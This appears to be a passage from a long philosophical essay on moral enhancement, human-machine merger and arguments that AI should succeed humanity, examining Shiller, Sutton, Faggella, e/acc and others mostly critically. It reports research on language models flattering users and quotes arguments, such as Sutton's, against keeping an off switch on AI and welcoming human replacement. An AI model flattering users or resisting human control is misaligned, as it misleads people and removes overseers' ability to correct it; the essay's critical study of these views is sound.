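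Persson and Savulescu reply that someone with more sympathy would still act for reasons, as naturally kind people do now, and that nobody thinks naturally kind people are less free. Elsewhere they go further and imagine a God Machine, which monitors every brain and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a terrible crime. They accept that it would take away some freedom but think the loss could be worth it.

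Harris seems right that the God Machine would make us less free, although few people would object to losing the freedom to commit murder. His argument is much weaker against a mild treatment that leaves people able to do wrong. But such a treatment is a problem for Persson and Savulescu, because it would also leave the one-in-a-million fanatic able to do wrong. A treatment reliable enough to rule out Ultimate Harm would have to work much like the God Machine.

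Flawed people would also have to design the treatment. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that the moral failings said to make the treatment necessary would also make it fail. For example, if voters are too selfish to pay for clean energy, they probably wouldn't pay for a treatment to make them less selfish.

This is not quite decisive, because people can sometimes treat a weakness that they cannot overcome. An alcoholic who might not have the resolve to refuse every drink in the evening may have enough to swallow one pill that morning that will make drink sickening. But he chooses his own treatment, whereas a government would choose this one for everybody, and governments have often mistaken obedience for virtue.

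### Drugs that make people good

No such treatment exists. Much of the early optimism came from research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues had male students inhale either oxytocin or a placebo and then play a game for money. An investor received 12 units and could send some or all of them to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Thirteen of the 29 investors on oxytocin sent everything, compared with six of the 29 on the placebo.

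The strangers who had inhaled oxytocin gave back no more than the others did. At best, then, the hormone made people more trusting but not more trustworthy, which would make them easier to swindle. A 2020 replication by Carolyn Declerck, Fehr and colleagues, with 677 participants, found no overall effect on trust. Between the two studies, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own countrymen over foreigners. This would worsen the bias that Persson and Savulescu want to cure, but De Dreu's samples were also small, so the result deserves the same caution.

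In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues tested how the antidepressant citalopram, which raises serotonin activity, affected the amount of money people would give up to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. People on a placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. After a single dose of citalopram, people gave up about 60p and 73p. Both amounts rose by roughly the same proportion, so the drug may have made pain seem worse in general without making anyone kinder.

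In an earlier experiment, from 2010, Crockett's group found that citalopram made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others. Some moral philosophers would consider this an improvement and a utilitarian would consider it an unwanted effect, so it would be hard to say what counts as success.

### Advice from machines

If changing people is so difficult, perhaps they could get better advice. In 2018 Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini proposed an artificial moral adviser, a program that would learn a user's moral values, gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fitted both. Language models have since made something similar available to anyone with a phone. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times*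 column "The Ethicist".

*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers should build AI to support human flourishing, not merely to satisfy preferences. It points out that pursuing individual happiness can damage a community in the long run, and suggests that AI may have to consider wider social effects as well as what one user wants. Such a system could keep track of effects on distant people and future decades for users whose brains are still adapted to life on the savanna, without needing to change the users themselves.

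However, people may prefer AI models that flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends, and they rated its answers more highly.

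A more honest model could fix that, but it would not fix weak motivation, which is Persson and Savulescu's main complaint. Most people who ignore climate change have already heard that they shouldn't, and a terrorist would not ask for moral advice or take it. Machine advice looks most useful to well-meaning officials with hard decisions to make, who could do a lot of good with it but are not the main danger.

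### Power and wisdom

Ord's diagnosis in *The Precipice* (2020) is similar. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity has had "exponential increases in power without corresponding increases in humanity's wisdom". He thinks the stakes are high because our species is about two hundred thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more.

He also estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at less than 1 in 2,000 per century, and the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, more than 300 times as high. AI accounts for the largest share, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. These figures are one person's careful judgements about events that have never happened. *The Precipice*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical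 Reviews, notes that treating such thin evidence more sceptically could turn 1 in 6 into 1 in 1,000.

Ord's numbers could be right without anyone's brain needing to change. The wisdom he finds lacking is largely that of humanity as a group, which he thinks should cultivate virtues such as prudence. A group can become more prudent without its members becoming better people. Airline pilots have the same sort of brains as the pilots of 1960, but flying is now many times safer because of better aircraft, checklists, simulators and published accident investigations. Ord's practical suggestions, such as stronger international institutions to guard against nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also don't require changing people's brains.

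Near the end of the book, he does consider changing human beings, but for a different reason. He thinks that staying as we are for ever, even if it were perfectly safe, might squander our legacy because we would be giving up most of our potential.

*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* argues, however, that longtermism is not committed to transhumanism, partly because Ord would leave such choices until after a long period of reflection. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he wants posthumans soon, but he is not neutral, since his sentence about squandering our legacy favors changing humanity eventually.

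### Merge or fade

Persson and Savulescu fear what people will do with their machines, whereas Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI in 2015, have feared that the machines will outcompete people. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He says that superhuman AI is coming and "probably cannot be stopped", so humans should merge with it or expect to fade away. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling the *New Yorker* in 2016 that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

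Musk's reasoning is similar. According to an MIT Technology Review report republished by the website gotcha!, he responded to the threat from AI by calling for a "symbiosis with machines". His company Neuralink makes brain implants, which for now help paralysed people control computers, but he has justified the larger project as a way to keep humans relevant.

An AI might not want to be dominant. Animals compete for territory and mates because natural selection favoured those that did, whereas an AI gets its aims from training. A better argument for Altman's premise is that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek them without animal-like ambition. But then the danger depends on its goals. If people could build an AI that cared about human beings, they would have the "one team" that Altman says we should want without needing implants.

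Merging would not guarantee peace either. Human beings all belong to one species, and they have fought two world wars.

The human half of the merger is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer no faster through Neuralink's electrodes than over the telephone. Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received his implant in 2024, reached about 8 bits per second moving a cursor. This was a wonderful result for him, but that speed will not let anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

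Chess has already been through something like a merger of humans and machines. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today's programs are so good that a human partner adds little or nothing. If competition is the reason to merge, then once the human part stops contributing, competition becomes a reason to remove it. The argument was meant to save humans from fading away, but it seems to recommend replacing them gradually. Someone who got an implant to stay competitive would have to keep replacing parts of himself until nothing was left to slow the machine down.

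### Whether anyone has to race

According to The Nation (2026), Altman's essay says that humanity will not exist in its current form for long. That is a fair summary of his prediction, but as Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* correctly argues, predicting an outcome is different from recommending it. Altman might prefer merging purely as a defense, as someone might prefer surrender to death. If so, his preference gives us no reason to think that merged beings would be better than people.

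Altman's own feelings seem warmer than that. In the 2016 interview he said of having our brains uploaded, "I'd love that". Truthdig's article on Altman goes too far in concluding that his good outcome requires everyone to become software and that those who refuse will be slaves. He called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and he allows in his essay that we might just become very close friends with a chatbot. His remark about slavery also included the possibility that we enslave the AI, not only that it enslaves us.

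The weakest part of Altman's essay is the claim that nobody can stop these technologies. His evidence is that scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. But scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed human clone. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. Restraint has also failed, as when the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. These cases suggest that even imperfect restraint can delay a technology or its spread for decades.

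It is also odd to hear that a technology is unstoppable from a man who was helping to build it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that such writing describes the future as both a contest and fate. These descriptions do not fit together well, because there is no race to win if the outcome is fixed, and if it is not fixed, one option is to build the rival later or not at all.

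*Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and favours speeding up the fusion of human and machine instead. This objection to limits becomes stronger as more people become able to build dangerous systems. But if merging with machines worked as a defence, it would hardly be voluntary, since people who declined would have to compete with the machines unaided. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* suggests that people could instead organise in something like a trade union for humans.

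Ord worries that a few rogue actors could defeat any ban on a new technology, so he recommends only caution with AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Defending the far future*, replies that rogue actors would defeat regulation just as easily whenever it conflicted with profit or national interest. The same reply applies to Altman, who ends his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could agree on how eight billion people should merge with machines, they could presumably agree to build the machines more slowly.

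## The case for giving way to artificial successors

Altman and Musk proposed merging with machines so that machines would not push humans aside. By contrast, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people learn to build creatures whose lives are much better than ours, the good and decent thing for humanity to do is to die out gradually and leave the planet's resources to them. Other defenders of replacement appeal to evolution or to the destiny of the universe. Shiller's argument relies on neither, and he states his premises clearly enough for readers to see where they disagree.

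### Shiller's premises

Two of the premises concern engineering. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they could be conscious, fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematical theorems. He argues briefly that neurons control what we do, so if other materials can do what neurons do, the right arrangement of them should act as we do. He admits that whether such a creature would also feel anything is debatable, but he assumes without argument that it would.

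He also assumes that our faults would be fairly easy to leave out. Evolution has given us stiff joints, desires we cannot satisfy and a tendency to treat outsiders badly, but someone designing a creature from scratch would not need to include any of these.

The remaining premise is moral, and Shiller derives it from a principle most people already accept, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. We should not improve our own lives if doing so would harm future generations far more than it would help us, even if our choice affects which people will exist. The last clause responds to a puzzle that Derek Parfit made famous. If we burn all the coal, we change who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so the people living in flooded cities two centuries from now would never have existed if we had stopped. If their lives are still worth living, we have not made them worse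 off, yet hardly anyone concludes that it was fine to burn the coal.

The Future Beneficence Principle is the same idea applied to benefits. If we could make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do so, even if this affects which beings will exist.

Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the first principle should accept the second, because it is hard to say why they should differ. One possible difference is that ruining the future is something we do, whereas failing to improve it is something we merely allow, but Shiller doubts that this distinction matters in itself. He suspects that its appeal comes from the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither principle mentions intentions. It also doesn't help to say that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. Our choice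 determines who will exist, so no particular future person's well-being goes up or down. A rule against lowering well-being can then only mean that we should not choose the future with less of it, which amounts to saying that we should choose the future with more.

He also makes the practical argument that nearly every large policy will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if the harms counted and the benefits did not, we could hardly do anything. This is true, but it only requires that benefits can make up for harms, not that we should pursue benefits for their own sake.

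Another explanation of why burning the coal is wrong is that it leaves future people without things they have a right to. A woman in a flooded city can complain that people knowingly flooded it, even if she would not have existed had they left the coal unburned. If we wrong future people only by leaving them without such things, we can accept the first principle and reject the second, because a woman who lives an ordinary human life cannot complain that several happier robots do not exist in her place.

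Shiller does not discuss this explanation, but a supporter could answer it with a different case. Suppose we could use up some resource for a small gain, and the people alive in 2300 would then live fairly well. If we conserved it, different people would be alive then, and they would live extremely well. Using it up seems to violate nobody's rights, yet many philosophers agree with Parfit that it would be wrong. Anyone who shares that judgement already accepts most of the Future Beneficence Principle.

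Shiller also points out that his argument resembles Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the same reasoning seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller thinks it irrelevant that such children do not emerge "directly from our genitals". He does not rest his case on Savulescu's principle, because the benefits he has in mind would go to the next generation and every one after it. If we could create a utopia that lasted for ever, we would have a correspondingly stronger reason to have artificial children instead of biological ones.

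### The conclusion and its limits

Shiller concludes from these premises that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Under Shiller's proposal to "engineer the extinction" of humanity, the population could dwindle, with each generation much smaller than the one before. He rules out murder, does not ask anyone to commit suicide, and does not want replacement forced on people who oppose it. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. People may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, in which case nobody should stop them from having human ones.

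These limits make the thesis much more humane, but they also make it hard to carry out. If every generation were half the size of the previous one, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. South Korea's recent birth rate is even lower than this would require, without any coercion. But a small group that declined to take part could reverse the decline. The Amish double their numbers about every twenty years, and a thousand people growing at that rate would become more than eight billion in 460 years. If humanity shrank only by consent, the people left would probably be those who refused and their descendants. So Shiller's thesis may describe something that would be good for us all to do but that would not happen without force.

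### A worked example

Suppose each generation has 1,000 units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and has a well-being of 50, on a scale where a life at zero is no better than no life at all. An artificial life uses 2 units and has a well-being of 90. In the middle row, medicine has made human lives as good as artificial ones.

| | Units per life | Number of lives | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
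|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present humans | 10 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Perfected humans | 10 | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Artificial beings | 2 | 500 | 90 | 45,000 |

The artificial population has nine times the total well-being of the human one, mostly because the same resources support more artificial lives. Even if those lives were no better than ours, their total would be 25,000, compared with 5,000 for the humans. If we cared only about the total, we would have to prefer 500 artificial lives with a well-being of 11 to the human population, since their total would be 5,500. Shiller avoids this result by requiring the new lives to be significantly better than ours. If we cared only about the average, efficiency would not matter, because the average well-being is 90 for the artificial population and 50 for the human one.

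The numbers in the last row come from the assumptions about engineering, and if the creatures turned out to feel nothing, every figure for their well-being would be zero. But even if the numbers are right, it does not follow that we should choose the last row. One future contains a hundred humans and the other contains five hundred different beings, so nobody's well-being rises from 50 to 90. The step from "the second group would be better off than the first" to "we should bring about the second group" relies entirely on the clause that it does not matter if our choice affects who exists. A critic can therefore accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion by denying that clause.

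The principle also requires the cost to us to be comparatively low. If the last hundred humans each lost 5 points because they were sad about being the last, the cost would be 500, against a gain of 40,000 in the first artificial generation alone. If they were miserable and lost 40 points each, the cost would still be only a tenth of that gain, and a smaller fraction once later generations were counted. Shiller says that humans would have to be able to die out in relative comfort, but a simple comparison of costs and benefits would not require this.

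### Three objections and three ways out

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life better, since a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He replies that we could build obstacles into artificial lives. If it is good for creatures to die, or to look for love and mostly fail because of their own neurotic insecurities, we can design them that way. We do not teach our children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency later, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right number of misfortunes.

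This answers the objection as he states it. But a woman who discovered that her parents had deliberately ruined her love affairs to improve her character would be furious, even if her character had improved. The designers would have to keep quiet about what they had done or hope that their creations did not resent it.

Shiller thinks creating artificial successors would be easier than perfecting human beings, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and removing one fault may cause a worse one elsewhere. He adds that perfected humans would still need food, space and property. The middle row of the table illustrates his point, since perfected humans reach only a fifth of the artificial total. This comparison assumes that humans will always need human bodies. If people can survive mind uploading, they could need as few resources as any other software, and the argument from efficiency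 would then be a reason to transform existing people.

The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans, who share roughly the same physiology and psychology. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety, and he would allow a token number of humans to remain. He adds that humans have been terrible for natural diversity, and that an artificial population might return part of the Earth to nature. This last reply fits awkwardly with a footnote in which he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much, and use the resources for artificial creatures.

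Shiller says that readers who cannot accept his conclusion may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he suggests three ways to do this. One is to deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller calls this position very reasonable but precarious for anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent, because scientific progress might undermine it. His 2017 guess that machines might equal us in every dimension of cognition by the end of the century already looks cautious.

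A sceptic could instead hold that human beings have a value that nothing else could replace, but Shiller cannot see what it would be. He considers naturalness, but thinks it arbitrary to treat it as a chief virtue. Finally, a sceptic could hold that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller describes as an extreme view with few adherents.

He makes this last way of avoiding the conclusion seem more restrictive than it is. A person can think we owe a great deal to whoever comes after us, including clean air and a working democracy, and still think we have no duty to make sure our successors are the happiest possible beings. Most parents probably hold a similar view about their own children.

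### Artificial offspring and the last generation

Shiller says the last humans need not despair, since they would have their artificial progeny for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this. He asks us to imagine that nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile, so no one comes after us. He expects people would lose much of their interest in life, even those who never wanted children. A scientist, for example, would have less reason to look for a cure that would take fifty years to find. Scheffler concludes that what we do now gets much of its value from a "collective afterlife", meaning the lives of the people who carry on after we die.

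John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts this and asks whether our successors have to be human. In the infertility case, we despair over strangers as well as our own descendants, so he infers that the next generation need not be related to us. He thinks it need not belong to our species either, as long as somebody continues to care about knowledge, art and relieving suffering. Robots with minds and values like ours could do that. They might do it better, because they would be less prone to disease, weakness of will and distraction, and they could survive a long voyage to another star. Making them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy.

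Danaher's case for creating artificial offspring, unlike Shiller's, rests on the meaning of our lives now. He says explicitly that it does not depend on how good the robots' lives would be for them. He also wants to keep open what he calls the biological pathway, so people could go on having children while gradually building a second line of heirs. Because these heirs must share our projects, he wants them to be at most slightly more capable than we are. A superintelligence might take little interest in, for example, our unfinished symphonies.

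To test his claim, Danaher imagines that the next generation consists entirely of such robots, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after you die. He thinks you would feel a despair like the one Scheffler describes. You might well, but in this story the humans are already gone and only the robots are left. A fairer test would take the infertility case and add the robots. If you would then feel as content about the future as you do now, Danaher is right that they can fully replace human descendants. Many people would probably feel consoled but not content, like a childless couple whose fortune goes to an excellent museum. That gives us some reason to make the robots, but it doesn't show that the last humans would give up little.

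### Mind children

The comparison between machines and children is older than either paper. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the children of our minds. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we, their aged parents, faded away. He found a precedent in the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that the first living things were clay crystals, which began to use carbon compounds that eventually managed without the clay. In Moravec's version, our genes are the clay. They produced brains, brains produced a culture that people pass on without genes, and culture is producing machines that could carry it on without people.

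Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025, uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints extracts from a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. The essay's writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He said that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

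The fact that most species eventually go extinct is a weak reason for humanity to give way to artificial successors, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies is a weak defence to a charge of murder.

The comparison with children has some force, because good parents accept that their children will do things the parents would not have chosen, and they don't usually resent being outlived. But parents can roughly predict how a child will develop, because a new baby is built on the same plan as billions of earlier babies. The child also needs about twenty years to become powerful. Even then, we don't rely only on trust, since the police can stop a man who tries to kill his parents, much as an off button can stop a machine.

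Having a child also does not normally threaten other people's children, but Sutton's successors would replace everyone's descendants, including those of people who had no part in making the successors. A child who exists has claims on its parents that an unbuilt machine does not have, and if we never build the machine, we deny nobody the chance to grow up.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on this in an interview. He said that counting AIs as our offspring should not reassure us, since the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sensible parents do not plan a son's whole career but do try to make him honest, and Patel suggested that we should treat AIs the same way. Sutton asked whether there are any values that we can all agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that we can still give children a good education.

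Sutton accepted more of this than his remarks about human DNA would suggest. He agreed that teaching general principles might help, and said it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", a requirement that would also rule out wiping them out. He also said that whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice. If it is, comparing AIs to offspring can express a welcoming attitude to AI but can't be an independent reason for it.

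### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, avoids part of this difficulty by asking for a "worthy successor", not just offspring. According to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he proposed at a symposium he held that advanced AI should have a moral aim, which is to produce a mind of such wisdom and power that you would be happy to let it decide, in our place, where life goes next.

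He held another symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described the following May. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him a brave man and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk he described consciousness as a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity is at present the torch that carries it, but another torch might carry it further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine. He thought it silly to tie our moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes". (Humans have 23 pairs.)

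Afterwards some of the guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then take it "off the leash", and accepted that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he would not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But people facing death would probably take little comfort in knowing that an AI had learned from their writing.

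Vox says this is not a fringe view and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the gathering. But attendance was by invitation, so it doesn't show how common the view is, and some guests wanted to transform humanity rather than replace it. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says he has often heard AI researchers at dinners and parties claim that people who favour humans over AI have a kind of mind virus. He thinks only a small number of researchers believe this, but that they hold very influential positions.

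Faggella's proposal is difficult to oppose because he defines a worthy successor as one to which you would gladly hand the future. The dispute is about what would qualify. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees described humanity to Faggella as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and something designed. Rees makes consciousness the condition for giving way, while Faggella requires much more, including moral value far beyond ours.

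His metaphor supports giving way less clearly than he seems to think, because one torch can light another without going out. To conclude that humanity should end, he also needs Shiller's premise of a fixed stock of resources, so that there is not enough fuel for both humans and their successors. He would then need to defend the claim that eight billion humans use up too much of a universe with as many stars as ours.

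### The will of the universe

Other arguments for replacement begin with natural processes already under way. Sutton told Patel that succession is inevitable because no government or consensus controls the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that either AIs or augmented humans will succeed us, so even if he is right, we could still have human descendants of a sort. His last reason is also weaker than it looks, because although humans did come to dominate less intelligent animals, the most intelligent humans often do not hold the most power.

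Sutton then takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it quickly. He regards this as one of the universe's great transitions and thinks we should be proud of our part in it. Present AI systems don't fit the story very well, since their developers train them and then have to study them to find out what they learned. In his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) also presents AI as the inevitable next step, to be met with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

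Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, said something similar years earlier. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism.

Something can be natural without being desirable, as smallpox was, and these arguments tend to give evidence only that our replacement by machines would be natural. T. H. Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin's theory and the grandfather of Julian Huxley, warned against confusing the two in an 1893 lecture. Some of his contemporaries thought that society should help the struggle for existence along because it had produced human beings. He replied that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not on imitating it. Even if evolution were certain to replace us with machines, we would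 still have to ask whether that would be good, and we might decide to resist for as long as we could.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon makes the most scientific version of the cosmic argument. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and wrote its manifesto under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) say that they aim to follow the "will of the universe". They start from the idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture useful energy from its surroundings and use it up. Life does this well, and large, intelligent civilisations do it better. So in their view the laws of thermodynamics favour ever larger and smarter civilisations, and we should encourage this tendency.

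They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". One can lack that allegiance without wanting to abolish biology, and the manifesto's stated reason for moving on is practical. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes, with general approval, the claim that consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars. Humans could continue to live on Earth while that happened.

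The physics does not support Verdon's conclusion. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, grants that life may be very good at producing entropy on a planet like ours, where there is no easy way to produce more. On the scale of the universe, however, black holes produce far more than living things ever could. If we ought to help the universe do what it tends to do, we ought to make black holes. Nobody in the movement recommends this, which suggests that its members already value intelligence and growth for other reasons, and have found a physical tendency that seems to support those values.

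It is also odd to offer to help bring about a future that the laws of physics make inevitable, since it would happen without venture capital. If those laws only make it possible, people will have to decide whether they want it, because the laws of physics don't determine whether it is desirable.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the idea of a cosmic purpose but does not want to keep human beings fixed. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people have no finished nature and must continually make themselves. Vox quotes her calling the older humanism, which locates value in fixed human traits, the "naive version". But if we have to make ourselves, the task belongs to us, and the universe has no authority over how we do it. Vox's reporter writes that value is always value to someone.

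A successionist could reply that each successor would also be someone, whose life would be valuable to them. This is a good reply, but it is Shiller's argument, which relies on the interests of the beings who would exist and no longer appeals to the will of the universe.

### Bootloaders and Nick Land

Musk's use of the word "bootloader" has changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls his August 2014 tweet hoping that we were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. In an October 2026 post, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars the bootloader's "great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says this turns an old warning into a form of success, but notes that he still worries about AI safety. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant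 life on Earth* (2026) understands him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us all.

The post does not go quite that far. It describes what would count as success for a bootloader, and a real bootloader stays on the disk because the computer needs it at every restart. Musk later told a podcast, on 1 December, that he wants a future in which both humanity and AI develop, as Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible, since a person can wish humans well and still measure humanity's success by what happens to something else, as Musk did in the October post.

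Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses an essay about the British philosopher Nick Land by Vincent Lê, a philosopher at Monash University. On Lê's account, Land believes capitalism is creating an artificial superintelligence and will end the human species in doing so. Land does not wish humans well, or claim that the world will be better without them. He wants to break our habit of supposing that reality revolves around us. Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê's judgement that the thought of nothing human surviving the near future is, for Land, "something joyous". Land is committed to an absolute and inhuman knowledge of reality, which he thinks humans can serve only by giving way.

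Shiller also ends by asking us to step aside, but he promises utopia in return. Land appeals to nothing most people want, which makes him hard to argue with. If someone says that knowledge matters more than every creature who might know or enjoy anything, the only reply is that this seems false. Land's view is useful mainly as a check on the cosmic arguments. If Verdon's successors turned out to be immensely powerful but miserable, they would still capture a great deal of energy, and a consistent follower of the will of the universe would have to welcome that outcome as gladly as Land would.

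### One measure of value

Most of these writers compare the human future with the artificial one by a single measure. Shiller mainly uses well-being, Verdon uses the size and intelligence of civilisations, and Sutton asks who is the most interesting part of the universe. If only one quantity matters and artificial successors can produce more of it with the same resources, any resources left to humans look like waste.

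This kind of reasoning gives strange results even without machines. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure than we do from whatever it consumes that we would maximise total pleasure by feeding it everything, including ourselves. Most people take this as a reason not to maximise total pleasure. Shiller's successors are much more benign than the monster, and he does not want them to consume people, but the reasoning in the table favours giving them our resources for the same reason.

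The reasoning would apply to the successors too. Suppose that their engineers design a newer model, which takes 1 unit of resources and has a well-being of 95. A thousand of these would have a total well-being of 95,000, more than twice that of the first artificial population. The first artificial beings would then have the same reason to die out that we had, and so would the newer ones as soon as somebody improved the design again. If technology advanced quickly, each population in the perpetual utopia that Shiller hoped for might last for a much shorter time than *Homo sapiens* has.

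*Alignment and succession*, an essay on LessWrong, gives an example of how someone can welcome a designed improvement without wanting to maximise it. It describes an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds for climbing, some produce peaches or walnuts, glowing mushrooms light the paths, and the bears never attack anyone. The writer thinks such a forest would be wonderful but would not want to replace all forests with it. We can want some of each kind without having to show that a wild forest is better.

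Defenders of the replacement view can reply that they were never trying to maximise anything. Shiller himself agrees that filling the Earth with identical creatures would be a loss, however happy they were. But the more defenders concede on this point, the less their argument supports human extinction. If variety matters as well as well-being, the world would gain a great deal from the first thousand artificial minds and lose a great deal with the last thousand humans. That is a good reason to create artificial beings with excellent lives, if we can, but a much weaker reason to stop having children so that there can be more of them.

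## The case for keeping human beings as they are

Shiller's comparison depends on how well the members of each population would live and how many of them the available resources could support. It gives no weight to the fact that the humans already exist and their artificial successors do not. Defenders of the preservation view think this fact should matter a great deal. But to protect the present human form, they also need a reason against humanity becoming posthuman slowly and willingly. A ban on killing would prevent a sudden end, and a reason to want someone to come after us would count against leaving the world empty, but neither applies to a gradual change that kills no one and leaves successors.

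### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. His example was his Oxford college, All Souls. He thought the college should refuse to become a different sort of institution if the change would destroy its identity, even if the change would produce more good research in the world.

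The argument depends on the difference between valuing a thing itself and valuing only the value it has. Anyone offered a twenty-pound note for a ten-pound note should take it, because a banknote matters only for what it is worth. Cohen thought it a mistake to treat colleges, works of art and people the same way. If we cherish something, we have a reason to regret losing it, even when we get something better in exchange.

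Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, describe a family with an arthritic old dog called Jessie. A friend offers them Sally, a friendlier puppy who could play with the children. Sally might well make a better pet, but a family that put Jessie down to make room for Sally would have failed to value Jessie. Cohen would say that Jessie has particular value, as the valuable creature she is, and personal value, because of her relationship to this family. A wedding dress may have only personal value, and a bride would be foolish to exchange hers for a prettier one she had never worn.

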